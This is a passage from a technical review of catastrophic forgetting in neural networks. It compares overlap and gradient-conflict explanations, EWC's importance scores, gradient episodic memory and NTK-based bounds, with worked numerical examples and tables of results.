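They also found that overlap between tasks did not by itself predict how much a network forgot. A network that had learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the next task was another pair of objects than when it was a pair of animals. But a network that had first learned two objects and two animals together, and was then trained on two new objects, forgot more about the old objects than about the old animals.

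Ramasesh and colleagues explain both results with a model in which only the last layer learns. It uses the formula derived above for $\Delta f(x)$, summed over the new training examples. If the old and new inputs share no active features, the old outputs do not change. If the new task is identical to the old one, overlap is at its maximum but nothing is forgotten, because the extra training pushes the outputs toward the correct values. In this model, overlap is necessary for forgetting but not sufficient, and forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity. The network trained only on objects had not learned to separate animals from objects, so both new tasks overlapped with the old one and the more compatible task caused less forgetting. The network trained on all four classes had learned this separation, which protected its performance on animals when it was trained on new objects.

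Whether a change to shared weights helps or hurts depends on its direction as well as its size, as the gradient-conflict account describes.

### Output-layer drift

In the class-incremental setting, the output layer adds a problem of its own. In the notation of Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, the logit for class $k$ is $z_k = w_k \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activity of the last hidden layer and $w_k$ holds the weights of that class. The gradient of the loss for those weights is

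$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - y_k)\,h,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. When the training data contain only new classes, $y_k$ is always 0 for every old class. The gradient is then always $p_k h$, and every step pushes the old classes' logits down on the new pictures.

Suppose a network trained to recognize cats is now being trained on cows. A cow picture has final hidden-layer features $h = (0.5, 1.0)$, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 and "cow" 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, one gradient step subtracts (0.1, 0.2) from the cat weights and adds (0.1, 0.2) to the cow weights. An old cat picture with $h = (1.0, 0.5)$ then loses 0.2 from its cat logit and gains 0.2 on its cow logit, so its margin shrinks by 0.4. The margin shrinks more when the two pictures' features overlap more.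 After enough steps the network may classify the cat as a cow even if its hidden layers have not changed, so you can't tell from the error alone whether the old features were lost.

Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, describe this *classifier drift* as pulling the boundaries between classes towards the new classes, which also distorts the boundaries among the old ones. This drift would help explain the 20% score in the class-incremental digit experiment described earlier. In the task-incremental setting, a separate output layer for each task prevents the drift, so any forgetting must come from the layers before it.

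Zhu and Jin favour a different explanation, in which the network's internal patterns collapse into a few dimensions and leave less room to keep tasks apart. They found that collapse and forgetting were correlated in four kinds of network, but this does not establish which causes the other.

### Why weight penalties do poorly when classes accumulate

van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, found that penalties such as EWC fail in the class-incremental setting, and that replay seemed necessary. The result has shaped how researchers use the method since. *Fishers for Free?* (2025), which presents a cheaper estimate of the Fisher information, tests EWC only in the task-incremental setting for this reason. There, penalties weighted by importance did significantly better than penalties that treated all weights alike.

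Recent methods that store no examples still score low. Liu and Chang divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into equal tasks, trained an image network on them in sequence, and then tested it on all 100 classes. The first row below gives the score of a network that classified every picture from the last task correctly and got all the others wrong.

| | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
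|---|---|---|---|
| Last task only, perfectly | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| EWC | 17.8% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 13.1% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Memory aware synapses | 29.5% | 23.4% | 13.2% |
| EWC with Liu and Chang's repair | 46.9% | 29.4% | 18.0% |

EWC did about as well as a network that had kept only its most recent task. One explanation, from Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, is that penalties on weights cannot teach a network to separate classes from different tasks. If cats and cows never appear in the same stage of training, the network may never have learned the difference, and a penalty can only hold a weight near a value it has already had. On this view, some of the missing accuracy is not due to forgetting. The repaired version scored well above the first row in all three columns, though, so the limit is not absolute.

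Liu and Chang blame the importance scores instead. The gradient above contains the factor $p_k - y_k$, which is close to zero for every class when the network is confident and right. With the empirical Fisher, a picture whose correct class has a probability of 0.99 adds $(0.01)^2 = 0.0001$ to the score of that class's weights, before multiplying by the squared activity. A picture at 0.60 adds 0.16, or 1,600 times as much. EWC computes its scores at the end of training, when the network is confident about most of its training examples, so it protects hardly anything. The exact Fisher shrinks more slowly. With two classes, it gives the first picture $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, about a hundred times the empirical value, which may be one reason the exact version did best in van de Ven's photograph experiment.

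The same weakness appeared in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), where the EWC penalty was only about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss when the Fisher scores were computed after training had converged. The workaround was to compute them earlier, at the tenth pass through the data, although the derivation of EWC assumes that training has reached a minimum.

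Liu and Chang's repair reverses the sign of every logit while computing the scores, so that confident correct answers produce large gradients. Training is unchanged. The repaired method beat EWC in all their experiments, but it did not stop forgetting. When they trained an image-and-text model on four tasks in a row, its accuracy on the first, answering questions about pictures, fell from 68% to 19% with EWC and to 34% with the repair.

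Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the fault to a more general cause, which is that EWC weights each old example by the squared size of its loss gradient at the output, so badly fitted examples dominate. In a small network trained with 5% of its labels deliberately wrong, the mislabeled examples supplied 78% of the total importance. Wiest divides out the gradient's size, which reduced their share to 5%.

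The gain in accuracy was modest. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of objects, the change raised EWC's score by 2.0 percentage points in a test with settings fixed in advance. On a series of language tasks, the two methods performed about equally. In Wiest's wider comparison on ImageNet-R, ordinary training scored 29.0%, EWC 59.8%, Liu and Chang's repair 56.9% and Wiest's version 63.3%. Better importance scores can help, but how much depends on the task, and the ranking of the repairs is not settled.

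### When protection accumulates

Long sequences of tasks create the opposite problem, because each finished task adds its own penalty for changing the weights. Suppose each task gives a weight the same importance and $\lambda$ is 1. When the tenth task arrives, nine penalties hold the weight at its old value and only the new task's loss pulls it towards the new solution, so the weight moves a tenth of the way. *NORACL* (2026) derives a similar decline for a fixed-size network under EWC, where the share of new information it can store falls as a power of the number of tasks.

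Peire and colleagues found that the penalties protected old learning too much on real data. They trained networks to recognise emotions from electrical recordings of the brain, one person after another, and compared EWC, synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses with ordinary training. The penalties preserved more of what the networks had learned about earlier people, but performance on the current person fell substantially, and none of the methods significantly improved results on people the network had not yet seen. Noise probably made this worse. EWC and synaptic intelligence both rely on squared gradients, which are large for weights that consistently matter but also for weights whose gradients fluctuate at random. In recordings full of muscle twitches and heartbeats, the strongest penalties may therefore protect weights whose gradients mostly reflect noise.

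## Is forgetting caused by conflict between old and new gradients?

According to the gradient-conflict account, a training step on new data damages performance on old data when the gradients for the two point in opposing directions, and improves it when they point in similar directions. Unlike the overlap account, it predicts whether a step will help or hurt as well as how much.

### The effect of one step

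Let $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradients of the loss on the new and old data at the current weights. Over a short enough distance a smooth loss is nearly a straight slope, so a small move $\Delta$ of the weights changes the old loss by about $g_{\text{old}} \cdot \Delta$. (The dot is the inner product: multiply matching entries and add the results.) A gradient step on the new data is $\Delta = -\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, which gives the *first-order approximation*:

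$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose a network has two weights, the gradients of the new and old losses are $g_{\text{new}} = (2, 1)$ and $g_{\text{old}} = (-1, 1)$, and the learning rate is 0.1. The inner product is −2 + 1 = −1, so a gradient step on the new loss raises the old loss by about 0.1 and lowers the new loss by about 0.5. If $g_{\text{old}}$ were $(1, 1)$, the inner product would be 3 and the same step would lower the old loss by about 0.3.

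Activation overlap is part of this formula. In the model used earlier to explain overlap, where only the output weights learn, the gradient of the loss on an input $x$ has entries $e(x)\,a_j(x)$. The inner product for an old input $x$ and a new input $x'$ is therefore

$$e(x)\,e(x') \sum_j a_j(x)\,a_j(x').$$

The sum measures the overlap, which determines how strongly one example affects the other. The signs of the two errors determine whether the effect is good or bad. If both outputs are too low, a step that raises one also raises the other, and both losses fall.

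The approximation ignores curvature, which matters more as the steps get larger. It is also uninformative at the start of new training, because the network usually already fits its old data, so the old gradient and the predicted change are both close to zero. To get useful predictions, researchers either recompute the gradients at every step or calculate the effect of the whole training run.

### Gradient episodic memory

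Lopez-Paz and Ranzato built a training method on the formula. *Gradient episodic memory* (GEM) stores some examples from each task. Before every step on the new task, the program computes the average gradient $g_k$ of the loss on the stored examples of each old task $k$. If the new gradient $g$ satisfies $g \cdot g_k \ge 0$ for every old task, the step goes ahead. Otherwise the program replaces $g$ with the closest vector that does satisfy the constraints:

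$$\min_{\tilde g} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|g - \tilde g\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g \cdot g_k \ge 0 \;\text{ for every old task } k.$$

With one old task in conflict, the solution is

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot g_k}{g_k \cdot g_k}\, g_k.$$

In the two-weight example, this gives $(2,1) + \tfrac12(-1,1) = (1.5, 1.5)$, which is at right angles to the old gradient. To first order, the step now leaves the old loss unchanged and lowers the new loss by 0.45 instead of 0.5.

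With several old tasks, the program has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Written directly, the problem has one unknown per weight, about 1.1 million for the image network in the experiments. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rewrote it with one unknown per old task, so it never had more than 19 unknowns.

GEM's constraint stops losses on old tasks from rising but lets them fall, so training on new tasks can improve performance on old ones. On the 20 rotated-digit tasks, with one pass through the data, GEM reached an average accuracy of 0.86 and a backward transfer of +0.05. Elastic weight consolidation reached 0.55 and −0.19. Training on all the tasks shuffled together gave an average accuracy of 0.83. On CIFAR-100 divided into 20 tasks, GEM's accuracy rose from 0.49 with 200 stored images to 0.65 with 5,120.

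These results are weaker evidence for the conflict account than they look. The corrected gradient equals $g$ plus a positive multiple of $g_k$, so each correction is also a training step on the stored old examples. GEM is in effect replay applied only when the gradients conflict, and replay reduces forgetting whatever its cause.

### A whole training run

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, calculated the effect of a whole run by assuming that the network's output is a linear function of its weights. This is approximately true of very wide networks, whose weights barely move in training. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights, $\phi(x)$, then stays the same throughout. If training on a new task moves the weights from $\omega_S$ to $\omega_T$, the output for an old input changes by

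$$f_T(x) - f_S(x) = \phi(x) \cdot (\omega_T - \omega_S).$$

This applies the first-order approximation to the output instead of the loss. Under the assumption, the approximation is exact over any number of steps. The inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which measures how far a step on $x'$ moves the output for $x$.

Let the rows of $\Phi_S$ be the vectors $\phi(x)$ for the old inputs, and those of $\Phi_N$ the same for the new ones. Let $\tilde y$ list the network's errors on the new examples before it trains on them, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of a standard penalty on large weights. The changes in the old predictions after training are

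$$\delta = \Phi_S \Phi_N^\top \left(\Phi_N \Phi_N^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \tilde y.$$

The table $\Phi_S\Phi_N^\top$ holds the kernel value for every pair of old and new examples. The inverse corrects for the similarity of the new examples to one another, since ten near-copies of one picture teach little more than the picture itself. Doan and colleagues define forgetting as $\|\delta\|^2$, the sum of the squared changes, and derive an upper limit on it. For one new task, the limit is

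$$\|\delta\|^2 \le \sigma^2 \cos^2\theta \; \|\omega_T - \omega_S\|^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how strongly the old outputs respond when the weights move in the direction that affects those outputs most, and $\theta$ is the smallest angle between any direction in weight space that the old task uses and any that the new task uses. The cosine of $\theta$ comes from a table of inner products between the two tasks' main directions, which Doan and colleagues call the *NTK overlap matrix*. The network forgets nothing if the two tasks use directions at right angles, or if it already gets the new task right and its weights don't move.

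Doan and colleagues tested the analysis on 15 tasks of rotated digits. Accuracy on the first task dropped less when the largest value in the spectrum of the overlap matrix was lower, as the limit predicts.

The analysis also reveals a weakness in GEM. With squared error, the gradient of the loss on an old example is its error multiplied by $\phi(x)$, so examples the network has learned well contribute almost nothing to the constraint. (Liu and Chang found the same fault in EWC's importance scores.) *Orthogonal gradient descent* (OGD) avoids this by storing the vectors $\phi(x)$ and keeping every update at right angles to them, but it also blocks updates that would have helped. Doan and colleagues' variant, PCA-OGD, stores the main directions of many such vectors instead of a random sample. The table gives the average forgetting, in percentage points of accuracy. A-GEM is a version of GEM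 that needs less computation and has one constraint for all the old tasks together.

| Method | Rotated digits | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.6 | 22.7 |
| A-GEM | 9.9 | 31.4 |
| OGD | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| PCA-OGD | 11.7 | 5.4 |

The two OGD methods did best on CIFAR-100, where the kernel stopped changing after the first task. On the digits the kernel kept changing, so the gradients stored by the OGD methods went out of date, while A-GEM recomputes its gradients at every step. This doesn't explain why A-GEM forgot more than ordinary training on CIFAR-100.

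### How similar are the tasks?

Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting increases as two tasks become more aligned. But in the last-layer model of Ramasesh and colleagues, forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity.

A linear model with output $w \cdot x$ and two tasks of one example each is the simplest case that shows the full pattern. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have length 1, the angle between them is $\theta$, and a single weight vector $w^*$ gives the right answer to both. Training starts from $w = 0$ and runs on each task in turn until that task's error is zero. A gradient step on one example moves the weights only along that example's input.

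After the first task, the weights are therefore $w_1 = (w^* \cdot x_1)\,x_1$. The part of $w^*$ still missing is at right angles to $x_1$. Let $n$ be the unit vector at right angles to $x_1$ for which $x_2 = \cos\theta\, x_1 + \sin\theta\, n$. The model's error on the second task, before it trains on it, is

$$r = (w^* - w_1) \cdot x_2 = \sin\theta \,(w^* \cdot n).$$

Training on the second task removes this error by moving the weights to $w_2 = w_1 + r\,x_2$. The move changes the answer to the first task by $r\,x_1 \cdot x_2 = r\cos\theta$. That answer was exactly right before, so the squared error on the first task is now

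$$(r\cos\theta)^2 = \cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta\,(w^* \cdot n)^2.$$

With $w^* \cdot n = 1$, the values are as follows.

| Angle between the inputs | Error to correct on task 2 ($\sin\theta$) | Share that reaches task 1 ($\cos\theta$) | Squared error on task 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

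Forgetting peaks at 45°, where there is a sizeable error to correct and much of the correction spills over.

The case also shows the limits of calculating the gradient conflict only once. When the second task begins, the error on the first task and its gradient are both zero, so the first-order formula predicts no forgetting at any angle, but conflict appears as soon as the weights move.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study linear models with more weights than they need, trained on tasks of many examples. They prove that learning each task to convergence projects the weights onto the nearest point that solves it. If some set of weights solves every task, no projection can increase the distance to it, so a model can forget an old task while moving closer to a solution for all of them. For example, suppose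 the first task has the single input $x_1 = (1,0)$, the second has a single input at 45° to it, and $w^* = (1,1)$ solves both. Learning the second task moves the weights from $(1,0)$ to $(1.5, 0.5)$. The model's answer to the first task changes from 1, which is correct, to 1.5, but the distance to $w^*$ falls from 1 to 0.71.

Evron and colleagues also found that intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after one pass through two tasks, but after many passes small angles cause the most. In the example above, repeating the two tasks for $m$ rounds leaves a squared error of $\cos^{4m-2}\theta\,\sin^2\theta$ on the first task. After ten rounds, the error is largest at about 13°, where it is 0.019, and at 45° it is below a millionth. When the tasks are nearly identical, learning both takes many rounds because each correction undoes most of the previous one.

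"How Catastrophic Can Catastrophic Forgetting Be in Linear Regression?" calls forgetting catastrophic only if the worst-case amount of forgetting does not shrink to zero as training continues. In linear regression, an endless supply of different tasks can cause this even when one solution fits them all, but a fixed set of tasks repeated in a cycle or in random order cannot.

### Do trained networks follow the same curve?

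Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, studied networks whose hidden layer also learns. A fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs, and a "student" network learns to reproduce the labels. Each of the two tasks has its own teacher, and the researchers set the angle between the teachers' input weights. The student uses the same hidden layer for both tasks but separate output weights for each. Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's error throughout training, and the predictions closely matched a simulated network with 10,000 inputs.

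In the simplest version, with two hidden units in the student and one in each teacher, forgetting was again worst at intermediate similarity. Lee and colleagues also used two-layer networks to reproduce the same pattern that Ramasesh and colleagues had found on CIFAR photographs. The curve therefore has the same shape in trained networks as in the linear case, but the amounts of forgetting cannot be matched because nobody can measure a single angle between two sets of photographs.

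Doan and colleagues found more forgetting with more similarity, but Lee and colleagues point out that they assumed a hidden layer that barely changes. That assumption alone doesn't explain the result, because the linear model above also has fixed features and its forgetting still rises and then falls as similarity increases. The upper bound that Doan and colleagues derived depends on similarity through both the cosine and the distance the weights must move. In the linear case these are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta\,(w^* \cdot n)$, and the bound exactly equals the squared error in the table. If the distance stays fixed as the tasks align, only the cosine changes and forgetting keeps growing.

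Whether the distance shrinks depends on whether the tasks share a solution. Suppose the two inputs are identical but the correct answers are 0 and 1. No weights can give both answers, so learning the second task leaves an error of 1 on the first. Tasks with similar inputs can therefore require different outputs. Lee and colleagues varied the similarity of the features (the input weights) separately from that of the *readout* (the output weights), and found that both affected forgetting in complicated and sometimes asymmetric ways. *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) analyses the same distinction in linear teacher-student models. "Task similarity" alone is too imprecise to predict how much a network will forget.

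### Forgetting between tasks at right angles

In the linear case, orthogonal tasks never interfere with each other, but *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that a neural network can forget even when its tasks are orthogonal.

Each task consists of four noisy clusters of points. Two clusters on opposite sides of the origin carry one label and the other two carry the other, an arrangement known as XOR, in which no straight line can separate the labels. The cluster centres of different tasks are at right angles to each other. The network has one hidden layer and trains on the tasks in turn by ordinary gradient descent.

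Although the centres are at right angles, the individual points are not, because each contains noise. The noise in an old point overlaps slightly with the new centres, and the noise in a limited number of new points does not average out to zero. Suppose there are $K$ tasks of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, the network has $m$ hidden units, and it trains on each task for $T$ steps. Taheri and colleagues prove that the training loss on task $k$ changes by at most about

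$$\frac{\eta T}{d}\sqrt{K-k}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{d\,\text{polylog}(d)}\right) + \frac{(\eta T K)^2}{\sqrt{m}},$$

leaving out constants and some logarithms ($\text{polylog}(d)$ is a power of $\log d$). More training points shrink only the term with $n$, and a wider network shrinks only the term with $m$. Every term grows with the length of training. To guarantee that forgetting vanishes as $d$ grows, the network needs enough data, enough width and an early stop, all at once. The width the proof requires is enormous, of the order of $d^8K^4$, which for two tasks in ten dimensions is 1.6 billion hidden units. Taheri and colleagues report the same trends in much smaller networks.

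The $n$ in the formula is the number of points in the later tasks, so extra new data reduces forgetting of the old task. One experiment trained networks on 50 images of the digits 0 and 1, then on varying numbers of 2s and 3s for the same number of steps. Networks that received more new images generally forgot less. With few images, the updates contain more of each image's accidental detail, which can interfere with the old task even if the digits themselves do not. Wider networks also forgot less, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 hidden units made almost no difference.

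Taheri and colleagues also considered a penalty that pulls all the weights equally towards their values after the previous task. In very wide networks, this penalty has the same effect as a smaller learning rate, so it does not fundamentally reduce forgetting there. The result does not cover weighted penalties like EWC's.

### Steep directions

In deeper networks, the curvature that the first-order formula leaves out can account for most of the damage. Let $\theta_1$ be the weights after the old task and $\Delta\theta$ the change that new training makes. A second-order approximation of the rise in the old loss is

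$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_1 + \Delta\theta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_1) \approx g_{\text{old}} \cdot \Delta\theta + \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H \,\Delta\theta,$$

where $H$ holds the curvature of the old loss, as in the derivation of EWC. If old training reached a minimum, $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero and only the curvature term remains. It is large if $\Delta\theta$ points in a direction in which the old loss curves steeply.

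In trained networks, the old loss curves steeply in only a few directions. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, and the old loss has a curvature of 100 in ten directions and zero in the rest. A random step of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.05 on average. If a tenth of the step's squared length lies in the ten steep directions, the loss rises by 5, or 100 times as much.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* that nearly 10% of the new-task update lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the old task's loss rises most steeply. This held for several kinds of network, and even when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. They estimated that this alignment caused about a thousand times as much forgetting as random changes of the same size,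 which did almost no harm.

This helps explain why a 1986 guess recounted by van de Ven and colleagues proved wrong. The guess was that many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, which would have been roughly right if the updates pointed in random directions.

Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to the weights that old training leaves behind. In a network of two linear layers with output $W_2W_1x$, a step on a new input $x'$ changes the first layer by $-\eta\,W_2^\top e\,x'^\top$, where $e$ is the gradient of the new loss with respect to the output. Through the first layer alone, the output for an old input $x$ then changes by

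$$-\eta\;W_2W_2^\top e\;(x' \cdot x).$$

The error passes through $W_2$ once on the way back and again on the way forward. If old training left $W_2$ with a strength of 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the change is multiplied by 9 in the strong direction and by 0.01 in the weak one. New training therefore acts mainly through the directions the old task relies on. Training with a penalty on large weights tends to produce this imbalance, and the effect grows with depth. The linear theories may not predict it because a single layer has no $W_2$. Peng and colleagues prove the result only for deep linear networks and the first step of new training. Their evidence for ordinary networks comes from experiments.

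They also tested the cause by reducing the alignment directly. Existing projection methods keep updates away from directions that matter in the forward pass but not from those that matter in the backward pass. Adding a backward projection reduced the alignment further. On CIFAR-100 divided into 20 tasks, the added projection improved one such method's backward transfer from −10.7 to −0.9 percentage points and its final accuracy from 82.9% to 90.3%. The updates did not get smaller and the old loss did not get flatter, so the reduced alignment probably caused the improvement.

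In the same experiments, Peng and colleagues compared the actual rise in the old loss with the first-order and second-order estimates. The first-order estimate captured little of the rise and sometimes predicted that the old loss would fall. The second-order estimate followed the rise well early in new training but then fell short of it, so effects beyond second order also contribute.

### Adding up alignment over training

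An estimate made at the old weights might fail only because the gradients change as training proceeds. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, instead add up the inner products along the whole path of training. For an old task $i$, their *cumulative gradient alignment* is

$$\mathcal G_i = \sum_t \eta_t\;\mathbb E\left[\,g_i(w_t) \cdot g_{\text{new}}(w_t)\,\right],$$

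where the sum runs over all the later training steps and both gradients are taken at the current weights $w_t$. They assume that no example's loss has a gradient longer than $L$, and that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance in weight space. The expected rise in the old task's training loss is then at most

$$-\mathcal G_i + \frac{\beta L^2}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2.$$

The proof applies the first-order approximation to each step, uses $\beta$ to bound the error from curvature, and adds up the steps. It does not depend on the type of network. The resulting bound is lower when the old and new gradients are positively aligned and higher when they conflict. The curvature term grows with the number of steps if the learning rate is constant, but stays bounded if the rate decays in proportion to one over the step number.

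Zheng and colleagues measured the alignment between old and new gradients in a network that learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. Under a constant learning rate, the alignment was large and positive, especially for the earliest tasks, so the first-order terms alone predicted that the old losses would fall substantially. Yet forgetting was generally worse with a constant rate than with a decaying one. Recomputing the gradients at every step therefore does not make the first-order estimate reliable when the steps are large.

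This can happen even with a single weight $\theta$. Suppose the old and new losses are both $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, and the learning rate is $2/h$. Each step flips the sign of $\theta$, so neither loss changes. The two gradients are identical, and the first-order formula predicts that each step lowers the loss by $2h\theta^2$, but the curvature term cancels this exactly.

The experiments also compared ordinary training with GEM and A-GEM. GEM had the highest accuracy and the least forgetting when the learning rate was constant. Its lead was smaller when the rate decayed within each task and reset at the start of the next. When the rate kept decaying across tasks, all three methods forgot almost nothing but had similarly low accuracy, because they learned little from the later tasks.

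### What the theories average over

All these theories predict how much of a task a network forgets overall. GEM constrains the average loss on each task's stored examples, and Peng and colleagues approximate the loss over the whole old data set. Zheng and colleagues derive a limit that is averaged over the old examples, random draws of the training data and the order of training, so it need not hold in any single run.

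The kernel analysis comes closest to individual examples, because $\delta$ has one entry for each old input. But Doan and colleagues square the entries and add them up, so different patterns of change can give the same total. If four old predictions change by 2, 0, 0 and 0, the total is 4, the same as if each changes by 1. If every prediction has a margin of 1.5, one answer is lost in the first case and none in the second. The first-order formula can be applied to one old example as easily as to a whole task, and researchers have since tested it that way.

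## What do these explanations imply for a single example?

Researchers mostly use the overlap and conflict accounts to explain forgetting over a whole task, but both also apply to single examples. On the overlap account, an old example is more likely to be forgotten the more its answer relies on weights that the new data change. On the conflict account, it is more likely to be forgotten if its gradient points against the gradient of the new data. A linear model with two weights is small enough to check both predictions by hand.

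### A worked example

The model's output is $w \cdot x$ with weights $w = (0.2, 1.0)$, and its answer is the sign of the output. The new example is $x' = (1, 0)$, and the output for it must change from 0.2 to −1. As Evron and colleagues explain, gradient descent on a linear model with more weights than it needs makes the smallest change in the weights that fits the new data. For one example, the change is

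$$\Delta w = \frac{y' - w \cdot x'}{\|x'\|^2}\,x' = \frac{-1 - 0.2}{1}\,(1, 0) = (-1.2,\, 0).$$

The output for any old example $x$ therefore changes by $-1.2\,(x \cdot x')$. The model answered all four old examples below correctly before the update. The right answer is positive for A, B and C and negative for D, so the margin $m$ is the output for the first three and the negative of the output for D. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, the two-class form of the loss defined earlier. The estimate comes from the first-order formula.

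| Old example | Overlap $x \cdot x'$ | Margin before | Margin after | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.20 | +0.21 | +0.26 |
| B (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.30 | +0.29 | +0.35 |
| C (0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.05 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| D (0.6, −0.4) | 0.6 | 0.28 | 1.00 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

The model now gets B and C wrong. Overlap correctly gives the size of each change, since A, B and D have the same overlap and their outputs all fall by 0.72. But the model still gets A right, gets B wrong, and has a larger margin on D than before. C has a sixth of the overlap and its output falls by only 0.12, which is still enough to make the answer wrong.

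The first-order formula predicts the correct sign for the change in D's loss and ranks the other three correctly by how much their loss rises. But this ranking doesn't show which examples the model still answers correctly. The loss on A rises more than four times as much as the loss on C, yet the model still gets A right.

An answer flips when an update reduces its margin by more than its starting value. This update reduces A's margin by 78% and B's and C's by 171%. The percentages for B and C are the same because C is B scaled to one sixth, which reduces the overlap and the margin by the same factor. The starting margin alone would not be enough either, because it would rank D as more vulnerable than B.

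C resembles the duplicate-question example described earlier, in which the model lost a lead of only 0.07. Jin and Ren traced that flip through the logits. On the corrected question, the update lowered the logit for "not" by 3.38 and the logit for "duplicates" by 3.78, which did not matter because neither word had a realistic chance of being chosen. Roughly a tenth of each drop carried over to the old question, where the two logits fell by 0.26 and 0.40. Equal drops would have left the answer unchanged, but the difference of 0.14 was larger than the lead, so the answer flipped. When there are several possible answers, an account must therefore predict how the correct answer's logit moves relative to the other answers' logits, as well as how far the outputs move.

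### Rare examples in an average

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight a Fisher score, which is its average squared gradient over the old examples. Suppose 99 of 100 old examples depend only on one weight, the last depends only on another, and each example's gradient on its own weight is 1. The Fisher scores are then 0.99 and 0.01.

Suppose that both weights start at 0 and the new loss, $\tfrac12(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12(\theta_2 - 1)^2$, pulls them towards 1. Under a penalty of strength $\lambda$, each weight settles at $1/(1 + \lambda F_i)$. With $\lambda = 10$, the shared weight moves by 0.09 and the other by 0.91. If every old example has a margin of 0.6 that shrinks by the distance its weight moves, the network retains the 99 and loses the lone example. Raising $\lambda$ to 100 would preserve the lone example by limiting its weight to 0.50, but the shared weight could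 then move only 0.01, so the network could use it to learn almost nothing new.

EWC approximates the total loss on the old data, and the lone example contributes only a hundredth of that loss, so this is not a mistake in the approximation.

Some ways of computing the scores make the imbalance worse. Van de Ven describes a batched shortcut that squares the summed gradients. If all 100 examples are in one batch and their gradients have the same sign, the shortcut gives scores in a ratio of 99² to 1, or 9,801 to 1. Averaging scores over stages of training can also understate a weight's importance. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) gives the case of a weight that matters greatly to one batch of data and little to the next, so the average of its two scores is too low for the first batch.

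Real gradients are not all 1, and this can reverse the result. Liu and Chang's analysis implies that confident answers add very little to the scores in the empirical Fisher. If the lone example's correct answer has a probability of 0.60 and the other 99 are at 0.99, its weight scores 0.0016 and the shared weight about 0.0001, so the lone example gets 16 times as much protection. An uncertain answer usually has a small margin, so this version of the score happens to give more protection to examples that are close to flipping. If the lone example is the confident one, it gets practically no protection.

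Methods based on gradient conflict also average over examples. If the gradients of nine stored examples each have an inner product of +1 with the new gradient and the tenth has −5, the average is +0.4. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) therefore allows the step, although it increases the loss on the tenth example a lot.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *FOGO*, show that a rare group can lose out even when its data are still in the training mix. Let a common group make up a share $p_D$ of the data and a rare group a share $p_R$, with gradients $g_D$ and $g_R$. A small step on the combined data raises the rare group's loss whenever

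$$g_R \cdot g_D < -\frac{p_R}{p_D}\,\|g_R\|^2.$$

If the rare group is one example in 100 and both gradients have length 1, an inner product just below −0.01, or an angle of 90.6° between the gradients, is enough for a step to raise the rare group's loss. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 after cutting five of the ten classes to a tenth of their data. While the updates favoured the common classes, each step raised the loss on the rare ones, by as much as 0.10. They measured groups of classes, so applying their results to a single example is an extrapolation, but the formula holds for a group of any size.

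### Protection that ignores direction

Averaging is not the only reason a weight penalty can fail an individual example. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, measured forgetting on an old task by its worst example. They took each example's shortfall from a margin of 1, squared it and kept the largest. A value below 1 guarantees that every old answer in the task is still right. (*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) later proved a limit for such classifiers that does not depend on how complex the problem is, but for forgetting averaged over tasks.)

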